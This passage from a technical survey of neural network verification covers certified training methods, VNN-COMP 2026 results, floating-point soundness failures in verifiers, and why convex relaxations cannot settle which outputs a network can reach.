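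Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss. The first is *discontinuity*. CROWN's lower line switches from slope 0 to slope 1 when u rises above −l. For a pre-activation that ranges from −1 to u, CROWN's lower bound on the ReLU's output is 0 when u is just below 1 and −1 when u is just above 1. A tiny change in the weights can thus make the loss jump, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. Symbolic intervals have a similar problem when a neuron changes from stable to unstable.

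The second property is *sensitivity*, which measures how far the loss departs from a straight line when the weights change slightly. Fast-Lin's bounds are continuous, but its slopes u/(u − l) are ratios of bounds that depend on similar ratios in earlier layers, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of even a small step. IBP is continuous and comparatively insensitive. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the other relaxations to improve one of these properties, they often made another worse.

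Lee and colleagues had earlier given a theoretical explanation based on the smoothness of the loss, but their theory assumes continuity, so it does not cover CROWN or symbolic intervals. Others suggested that tighter relaxations restrict the network too much. It is still unclear whether a better optimiser would let tighter relaxations outperform looser ones. Baader and colleagues' result about the maximum function shows a limit on what any single-neuron relaxation could achieve.

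Early in training, IBP's intervals can also grow enormously from layer to layer. Training therefore usually starts with a few passes through the data using the ordinary loss, then increases the radius gradually from zero. The first version of IBP training needed hundreds of passes to increase the radius. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the process by starting from smaller random weights and adding a penalty that limits how much the intervals grow.

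### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training with IBP produces networks that are easy to verify but make many errors on ordinary inputs, while adversarial training produces more accurate networks about which verifiers can rarely prove much in a reasonable time. Adversarial training approximates the worst-case loss from below, and IBP approximates it from above. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes a family of *expressive losses* that move continuously from the loss under attack to the IBP loss as a parameter α goes from 0 to 1.

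MTL-IBP, one of the most successful methods, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

loss = α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss)

CC-IBP averages the margins instead and then computes a single loss. Suppose there is one wrong label, the attack finds a margin of 1, and IBP's lower bound is −3. The attack loss is 0.31 and the IBP loss is 3.05. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.59. CC-IBP's averaged margin is 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.44.

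SABR, another successful method, applies IBP to a small box around the input that an attack finds, instead of to the whole region. The box's width is a fraction τ of the region's width, so a small τ makes SABR resemble adversarial training.

None of these losses is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust on its training examples. The final result is still sound because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

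Mixed losses also leave more work for the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained two CIFAR-10 photograph classifiers at radius 2/255, using settings from earlier papers:

| Training | Correct on unchanged images | Proved robust by CROWN | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

The MTL-IBP network is much more accurate and withstands attacks on more images, but CROWN proves slightly fewer images robust for it. Most of the improvement in robustness can be proved only with branch-and-bound. In the original MTL-IBP paper, branch-and-bound proved about 63 per cent of images robust with these settings.

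Training also takes longer. For a small network tested in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), IBP took 77 minutes and MTL-IBP took 183.

### The price in accuracy

Researchers judge these networks by *standard accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly, and *certified accuracy*, the share that it labels correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues report the results. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of 10,000 test images.

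| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ordinary width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
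| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Modern image classifiers trained without a guarantee exceed 95 per cent standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Requiring a guarantee therefore lowers this accuracy by more than 11 points at radius 2/255 and by nearly 38 points at 8/255.

The timeouts matter most at the smaller radius. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the ordinary one, but the verifier left more of its images undecided. If every undecided image were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 per cent for the ordinary one, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two. At 8/255 a better verifier could raise certified accuracy only a little, because for about 20 per cent of the images the network labels the unchanged image correctly but α,β-CROWN found a real counterexample.

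About 5 per cent of the 60,000 proof attempts (2,994) timed out. The competition used 60 of these problems, chosen to include many slow ones and 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, 27 with a proof and 11 with a counterexample. One proof took 1.9 seconds and another 518. Vibecheck, the runner-up, settled 33.

Verifying whole test sets can take a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks were best. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of continually raising time limits to prove a few more images robust.

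#### The best published figures

Comparing certified training methods is difficult because most of them can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's *Pareto front*, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. They compared their results with *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that had already retuned the main methods. Each cell below gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. The first two columns show MTL-IBP networks with high certified accuracy, and the last shows the competition networks of ordinary width.

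| Dataset and radius | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% | 83.54%, 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 57.19%, 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% | 41.21%, 27.81% |

The competition networks have the best figures on CIFAR-10, while Kaulen and colleagues' network has the highest certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. SABR is often better when standard accuracy matters more. At radius 2/255, for example, it reached 81.96 per cent standard accuracy and 64.11 per cent certified accuracy.

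At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed in years. Shi and colleagues' 2021 IBP network reached 34.97 per cent, half a point below the best network in the table. Kaulen and colleagues found that changing only the random seed used in training can produce a standard deviation of up to half a point. Standard accuracy has improved more, from 48.94 to 57.19 per cent.

Many published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. When they chose the settings using separate images instead, the test results were almost always worse.

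### Are the networks over-regularised?

*Regularisation* is anything in training that restricts the network beyond requiring it to fit the data. One objection to certified training is that it regularises networks so heavily that they become easy to verify mainly because they can compute only simple functions. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) supports this for IBP, finding that the strong regularisation that makes IBP's bounds nearly exact also severely reduces standard accuracy.

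*CTBENCH* tests how much of this restriction is necessary. It measures *propagation tightness*, which is the width of the best possible box around the outputs divided by the width of IBP's box, after replacing the network with a linear approximation near the input. A value near 1 means that IBP is almost exact, which requires strong regularisation. In one of the benchmark's comparisons, networks with higher certified accuracy had lower propagation tightness, and the best networks had values close to 0. High certified accuracy in that comparison therefore did not depend on IBP being almost exact.

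The objection is therefore stronger against pure IBP than against the mixed methods, which regularise less and can achieve higher certified accuracy. But *CTBENCH* also finds that reducing regularisation in the wrong way can lower certified accuracy, especially at large radii.

Poor tuning explains another part of the accuracy loss. For CROWN-IBP, which combines CROWN and IBP bounds, *CTBENCH* reported 67.60 per cent standard and 57.11 per cent certified accuracy at radius 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues reached 76.33 and 60.94 per cent with the same method and architecture. They found that one important reason for the improvement was giving the ordinary loss more weight during training, which later papers had stopped doing.

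Even the best certified networks are still less accurate than adversarially trained ones. De Palma tries to narrow this gap by adversarially training a "teacher" network, then training a second network to minimise a certified training loss while keeping its last hidden layer close to the teacher's. De Palma reports that this significantly improves the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, and that the second network has much higher certified accuracy than the teacher.

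The objection remains hardest to answer at radius 8/255, where retuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all perform similarly and the wide competition network is no better than the narrower one. Neither weaker regularisation nor a larger network has so far raised certified accuracy much above 35 per cent.

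## Checking a claimed proof and what current tools can prove

Most people who rely on a verdict of "verified" can't repeat the computation, but they can ask what the tool proved and how.

### What to ask for

- The exact network file. A proof applies to one set of weights. Retraining the network, storing its weights in fewer bits or preparing its inputs differently produces another function, which needs its own proof.
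- The input region, in physical units where possible. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe asks whether camera movement can change how a robot's vision network labels indoor objects. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.
- The output set and the bound itself. If a margin has to be positive, a proved lower bound of 0.5 leaves room for small numerical errors, while a bound of 0.0000001 leaves almost none.
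- The arithmetic. This means the number format of the verifier, the number format of the deployed network, and whether the verifier rounds its bounds in the safe direction.
- The method. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, estimates a network's highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and returns "unsatisfiable" if those estimates rule out a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The tools NNV and n2v can produce proofs, but they also have a statistical mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.
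- The failures. A success rate means little without the number of attempts, the timeouts and the cases someone removed beforehand. For one benchmark of image transformers, the proposers removed most images with known counterexamples and those that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust.

### How rounding breaks a proof

The theorems behind convex relaxation are about real numbers, but computers round. The common single-precision format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217). Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations also matters, because a single-precision program that subtracts first and then adds 1 gets 1.

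A verifier rounds while computing a bound, so a bound it reports as slightly positive may really be slightly negative. The deployed network also rounds, so its outputs differ a little from those of the function the verifier analysed.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these errors can produce false guarantees. They trained robust classifiers for digits and small photographs and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses the solver Gurobi. They then looked for false claims in three steps:

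1. Take an image that MIPVerify declares robust and darken it until slightly more darkening would change the verdict. The smallest margin in the region around the image is then barely above zero.
2. Use the verifier to find an input in that region whose margin is close to this minimum.
3. Change small patches of that input at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, until the running network gives a different label.

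The final image still lies in the region that MIPVerify had certified as safe. Jia and Rinard found such images for several ways of computing the network's convolutions on ordinary processors and GPUs, each of which rounds differently. They also prove that borderline images exist for any continuous classifier that is robust on some input of a class and doesn't assign that class to every input. They made CROWN give wrong results too when they could choose the network's weights or architecture.

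A network's designer can make the effect much larger. In a simplified example, one neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 on some machines and 0 on others. Later layers can use this value to swap the labels. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the number format or the order of additions this way, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because that only describes the real-number function more accurately.

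The risk is small for an honestly trained network whose proved margin is far above the rounding error, but a buyer who receives both the weights and the proof from an untrusted supplier has much more reason to worry.

### Remedies for rounding

*Outward rounding* accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation. The verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up whenever they don't fit the number format. With three decimals, for example, ⅓ becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding correctly bounds the real-number result. The bounds may still exclude the deployed network's result if the verifier and the network add in different orders. A verifier that computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gets exactly 1, so rounding doesn't widen its bounds, but a deployed network that adds the 1 before subtracting outputs 0. On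 parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

A cruder bound holds for every order of addition. In single precision, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, this is about 0.0006. For the sum with 2²⁴ in it, the bound is about 4, which is larger than the switch's whole range. Very large weights that cancel each other are therefore a warning sign. The verifier must also carry these errors through the later layers, and Jia and Rinard note that fast convolution algorithms, which reorganise the sums, need further analysis.

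Another option is to change the deployed network. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which can avoid floating-point arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point numbers, whose rounding error has a known limit. Solvers can also model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but Jia and Rinard report that verification tools avoid this because it is slow. More recently, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certification of floating-point networks directly.

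#### Re-evaluating a dual bound

A checker can verify a dual bound without relying on the solver's rounding. In the earlier example of maximising x₁ + x₂, applying multipliers of ½ to the constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2 and adding the results gives the exact bound of 1.5.

Suppose the solver returns 0.4999 for both multipliers. The weighted constraints then add up to

0.9998x₁ + 0.9998x₂ ≤ 1.4997.

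Reporting 1.4997 as the bound would be wrong, since the true maximum is 1.5. The checker has to account for the missing 0.0002x₁ + 0.0002x₂, which is at most 0.0004 because neither variable exceeds 1. The corrected bound, 1.5001, is slightly loose but valid, and the checker can compute it with exact fractions.

A certificate from branch-and-bound needs multipliers for every case and evidence that the cases cover the whole input region. This is practical for a few thousand cases but much harder for the 1.5 billion in the largest drone-controller proof. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal and cite three papers on generating and checking such proofs. Even a correct certificate covers only the network as computed in exact real arithmetic, so the deployed network's rounding needs a separate argument.

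### Tests with known answers

Verifiers also have ordinary software bugs. On most benchmarks nobody knows all the right answers, so a false "verified" result may go unnoticed. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition address this problem.

SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer, using an encoding like the one behind the NP-hardness proof. The benchmark's author knows in advance which half of the formulas have a solution, and so knows every correct verdict. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. CORA answered 99 correctly and one wrongly. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, gave 65 correct answers and 14 wrong ones.

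Ladner and colleagues don't explain SuperSimple's errors, but rounding is a possible cause. A solution has to make one output at least 1 and another at most 0, and the second output is positive unless every input coordinate is 0 or 1. A tiny error in either bound could therefore wrongly rule out a solution.

SoundnessBench contains 60 properties of two image networks, some of them with planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find.

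| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

SuperSimple's projected gradient descent found none of the counterexamples, so a failed attack of this kind is weak evidence that a property holds. The competition counts missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong answers, as well as false proofs, so NeuralSAT's eight errors and α,β-CROWN's one could be either.

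### The rules of VNN-COMP

These results come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Tool authors choose the settings, often separately for each benchmark, so an ordinary user may prove less with the same tool.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an undecided problem scores zero. The best tool on each benchmark then gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, with a minimum of zero. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, but a tool still gains points on average by guessing if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

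When tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If no tool does, every "verified" verdict earns points. A proof therefore counts as correct in the results if no other participant refuted it.

#### What counts as a counterexample

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that, because of rounding, the same input could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the runs twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. The looser rule accepted more counterexamples, and each one could cause other tools' proofs to be scored as wrong. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20 and NNV's from none to 19. nnenum also overtook NNV for fifth place.

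Before 2026, the checks also allowed small violations of the input limits, so a true claim could be wrongly refuted. For example, the maximum network's output never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, but an input of 1.000001 gives an output of 1.000001. To prevent this, the organisers now require the counterexample to satisfy the original input specification exactly. They recompute its outputs on an ordinary processor with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime.

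If those outputs violate the property exactly, any tool that reported "verified" on the same problem is wrong and loses 150 points. If the outputs only come within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the input still gets 10 points, but the other tools lose nothing.

Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. On a benchmark of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. None of the three received a penalty, so at least one problem must have earned points both for a proof and for a counterexample. Anyone who needs a definite answer to such a borderline problem has to choose which arithmetic the property refers to.

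### Results in 2026 and 2025

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 2 |
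| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 | 4 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | – |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 | 7 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 | – |

The 2025 rankings come from the scoring without tolerance. That year's regular track had only 16 benchmarks, so the scores aren't comparable across the two years. In both years, the best tools combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch-and-bound.

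The main change at the top of the competition rankings was Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It settled 92 per cent of the problems without a penalty, compared with 94 per cent for α,β-CROWN. Independent checks are more useful for software written this quickly, because a tool with a clean competition record can still have bugs that no benchmark exposed.

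Penalties for wrong answers changed the ranking. On a benchmark of small text classifiers, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 problems correctly, but its 86 wrong answers reduced its benchmark score to zero. Without them, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT. Most of Agate's losses appear to come from a late bug that, according to its author, produced invalid counterexamples.

ACT's results need more caution. It returned "verified" for all 200 problems on the image-transformer benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved only 123. These verdicts make up a quarter of ACT's proofs, and nobody refuted them. But the benchmark's proposers had already removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, and they warn that unsound tools may go undetected on it. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, which is another reason not to treat the 200 verdicts as established.

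### How much relaxation settles alone

SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. It never splits a problem into cases, so its results show roughly what attacks and relaxation can achieve on their own. It settled 1,551 problems, or 46 per cent of the regular track.

The attack did most of this work. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN. The 544 proofs are only 27 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN's, but this figure makes relaxation look weaker than it is. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and image-transformer benchmarks mostly exclude problems that plain CROWN can prove, and SuperSimple has no recorded results on several others. On the remaining 14 benchmarks the figure is 41 per cent, and it varies widely between them:

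| Benchmark | SuperSimple proofs | α,β-CROWN proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Digits under shearing | 53 | 64 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Text classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Networks rewritten to be harder | 28 | 96 |
| Networks for computer systems | 26 | 194 |
| Object detection | 8 | 66 |
| Certified training | 0 | 27 |

For the malware classifiers, relaxation alone is almost enough. The networks in the fifth row come partly from a program that turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function. Most problems in the certified-training benchmark were slow even for α,β-CROWN.

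### Which networks the tools could verify

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on networks of different sizes. Inputs are the numbers that can vary in the property.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Networks for computer systems | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
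| Image generators joined to a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

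The original verification runs on the aircraft networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 problems within 116 seconds per problem.

The parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of these allow only one pixel to change while others allow every pixel to change. A stability benchmark uses a network with 275 parameters and six inputs, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 of its problems. No other tool settled more than nine. These problems cover whole ranges of a drone's states, where many neurons can be unstable.

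No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. Their weights and many of their intermediate values can only be −1 or 1, so a small input change can switch an intermediate value from one to the other. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and the other nine remain undecided. These results all depend on short time limits, often 100 seconds per image, so the tools might be able to decide more properties with more time.

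### Transformers and language models

The image transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers of three attention heads each, and they classify only about 60 per cent of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation once training ends. Even for brightness changes of at most 1/255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems undecided, and Vibecheck left 89.

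The proofs in the text-classifier benchmark cover the classifiers but not the language model that supplies their inputs. That model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30 inputs for a separate classifier with 128 hidden neurons. There are two such classifiers, one of which recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each sentence, the input region is the smallest box containing the lists for a set of paraphrases.

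α,β-CROWN proved the correct label on 418 of these boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof covers a new paraphrase only if its list also falls inside the box, and nothing guarantees that it will. A counterexample, in turn, is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe covers a model that generates text. The smallest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the largest image transformer in the competition. NeuralSAT's developers have started working towards verifying large GPT models in a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*.

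## Why a convex outer set cannot settle which outputs occur

The competition properties all limit what a network may output. Some requirements also demand that certain outputs be possible. For example, the maker of a braking controller may need to show that the controller can command every force from zero to full braking and never commands more. This is an output reachability question, because the reachable set must equal a given set Y.

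### The two halves of the equality

The statement "reachable set = Y" combines two claims:

1. Nothing outside Y occurs: for every input x in the region, f(x) lies in Y.
2. Everything in Y occurs: for every output y in Y, some input x in the region gives f(x) = y.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) applies the same two conditions to the output set that a tool computes. It calls a set "sound" if it contains every output the network can produce and "complete" if it contains no others. This differs from the completeness of a verifier, which means that the verifier can always determine whether a property holds. The paper uses NNV, which has an exact method whose sets meet both conditions and faster methods whose sets are only sound.

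An outer set proves that nothing outside Y occurs if it lies inside Y. It can't prove that everything in Y occurs, because the reachable set could be any non-empty part of the outer set (unless the outer set is a single point). It can refute that claim, though, since a point of Y outside the outer set has no input. Running the network gives the opposite kind of evidence:

| Claim | An outer set | Running the network on finitely many inputs |
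|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside Y occurs | can prove it | can refute it |
| Everything in Y occurs | can refute it | can prove it directly only if Y is finite |

If Y is infinite, a proof that every output in it occurs has to cover all of them at once. One way is to give a formula that maps each output t to an input that produces it, such as (t, t) for the maximum network.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies whether the building blocks of modern networks can produce every point in their output space when their inputs are unrestricted. If every block can, so can the whole network, so a proof can treat the blocks separately. This argument requires that each block can receive every possible input. On a bounded input region, the first block's outputs may fill only part of the next block's input space, so the argument no longer applies.

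The paper also gives a case where some outputs cannot occur. If the matrix that produces an attention layer's values is not invertible, the layer's outputs all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. This subspace is a convex outer set, so no point outside it can be an output.

Froese and colleagues prove that deciding the unrestricted question for ReLU networks takes polynomial time with one input but is already NP-hard with two.

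### Two segments and a triangle

The earlier L-shaped example, y = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) with x between −1 and 1, shows how much a perfect convex relaxation can leave undecided. Its linear layer maps the input region to the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The ReLUs then fold this segment at the origin into two segments, one from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 1). *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) identifies this folding as the reason a ReLU layer can turn a convex set into a non-convex one.

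For larger ReLU networks, *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that the reachable set is a union of polyhedra whenever the input region is also a union of polyhedra. The two neurons here could give four pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. But x and −x are never both positive, and the only point where neither is positive is x = 0, so only the two segments remain.

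Both neurons have pre-activation bounds of −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation consists of

y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x, y₁ ≤ ½ + ½x  
y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ −x, y₂ ≤ ½ − ½x

Adding the two upper limits gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, so every output the relaxation allows lies in the filled triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The relaxation also allows every point of this triangle, because setting x = y₁ − y₂ satisfies all six inequalities. The outer set is therefore exactly this triangle, which is the convex hull of the two segments.

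This relaxation is exact for interval properties. It gives the true range of each output, 0 to 1, and the true maximum of every weighted sum of the two. But the triangle has an area of ½ and the two segments have an area of zero, so almost none of the outputs that the relaxation allows actually occur. For example, y₁ and y₂ each take every value from 0 to 1, but the pair (½, ½) never occurs.

A reachable set with zero volume isn't unusual. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input region, so its reachable set has at most as many dimensions as the input. If the network has more outputs than inputs, that set has zero volume in the output space. One of the competition's image generators takes five numbers as input, so its images form a set of at most five dimensions in a space with one dimension per pixel.

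Replacing the relaxation with an exact solver doesn't help if the solver only maximises linear functions of the outputs. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this kind of reachability analysis and notes that finitely many directions give a polyhedron containing the convex hull of the reachable set. In the two-segment example, maximising −y₁, −y₂ and y₁ + y₂ gives the triangle. Further directions don't shrink it, and the solver would return the same maxima for a network whose outputs filled the whole triangle.

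### When the safe set is not convex

The false outputs affect the claim that everything in Y occurs. If Y is not convex, they can also prevent a proof that nothing outside Y occurs.

Suppose y₁ is an acceleration command and y₂ a braking command, and the network must never give both at a strength of 0.3 or more. The network meets this requirement because one of the commands is always zero. The safe set, where at least one command is below 0.3, is not convex. The outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur, so every convex set that contains the reachable set also contains their midpoint, (½, ½). That point is outside the safe set, so no convex outer set can prove that the network meets the requirement.

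The proof also fails for any threshold above 0 and up to ½. At ½, every real output has a command that is at least ½ below the threshold, which is half of that command's range, so borderline cases and rounding do not explain the failure. Above ½, the forbidden region no longer touches the triangle, and the proof succeeds.

A tighter convex relaxation still cannot settle which outputs occur. The triangle is already the convex hull of a single ReLU's graph over its input interval. Multi-neuron and semidefinite constraints may add variables and exclude false combinations of hidden values, but the outputs they allow still form a convex set containing the reachable set. Even a completely positive programme, which has no relaxation gap, cannot exclude an unreachable output that lies in the convex hull of the reachable set.

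Moving the logic into the network, as described earlier for combinations of "and" and "or", turns the requirement into an interval property. The weaker of the two commands is

min(y₁, y₂) = y₁ − ReLU(y₁ − y₂)

This single output must stay below 0.3, and its true maximum is 0. But a verifier that relaxes the layers one at a time still allows (½, ½) as a pair of hidden values, so its upper bound is ½. The false points are now in a hidden layer, where they loosen the bound. The verifier can remove them by splitting into two cases at x = 0, because one of the commands is zero throughout each case.

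Non-convex requirements also arise in training. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) reports that the few existing methods that train networks using verification results cannot handle non-convex sets. Chung and Kousik's method works with the exact output set instead of a convex enclosure, and they used it on networks with up to 240 neurons.

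### False alarms

A *false alarm* is a failed proof of a true claim. It can happen because the outer set is larger than the convex hull, in which case a tighter relaxation is all that is needed, or because the hull itself contains forbidden outputs, in which case no convex outer set can prove the claim.

Robustness claims have a convex Y, so their false alarms all come from outer sets larger than the hull. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares error bounds from Wong and Kolter's relaxation with exact values from a mixed-integer solver, for digit classifiers trained with Wong and Kolter's method. This makes it possible to count the false alarms, which are the images that the network labels correctly under every allowed change but for which the relaxation gave no proof. Each row below is a separate network, trained and tested at the given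 radius.

| Radius | Exact robust error | Bound from the relaxation | False alarms | Share of failed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.38% | 5.82% | 1.44% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 10.68% | 17.50% | 6.82% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 25.79% | 35.03% | 9.24% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 48.98% | 62.49% | 13.51% | 22% |

Most of the failed proofs were therefore real errors or real vulnerabilities, even though these networks were trained to suit the relaxation.

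Wong and Kolter also use their bound to flag possible adversarial examples among new inputs. Even an exact verifier would flag some harmless inputs, because an unaltered image can lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a small change to it changes the label the network gives it. At radius 0.1, the network mislabels 1.89 per cent of unaltered images, while the exact robust error is 4.38 per cent. About 2.5 per cent of the images are therefore labelled correctly but have a differently labelled neighbour within the radius. An exact check would flag all of these. The relaxation flags roughly another 1.4 per cent, and a better relaxation could remove only those additional flags.

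False alarms can also make a reported number too small. ViTaX, the method of Wang and colleagues, ranks an image's pixels by how strongly they affect a particular wrong label, such as "60 kph" for a stop sign. It then looks for the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all change by ε without the wrong label overtaking the correct one. If the proof succeeds for five pixels and fails for six, ViTaX reports five. The guarantee for those five is valid with any sound outer set, but if the failure at six was a false alarm, the true answer is larger. The theorem that ViTaX finds the longest list therefore assumes a solver that is complete as well as sound.

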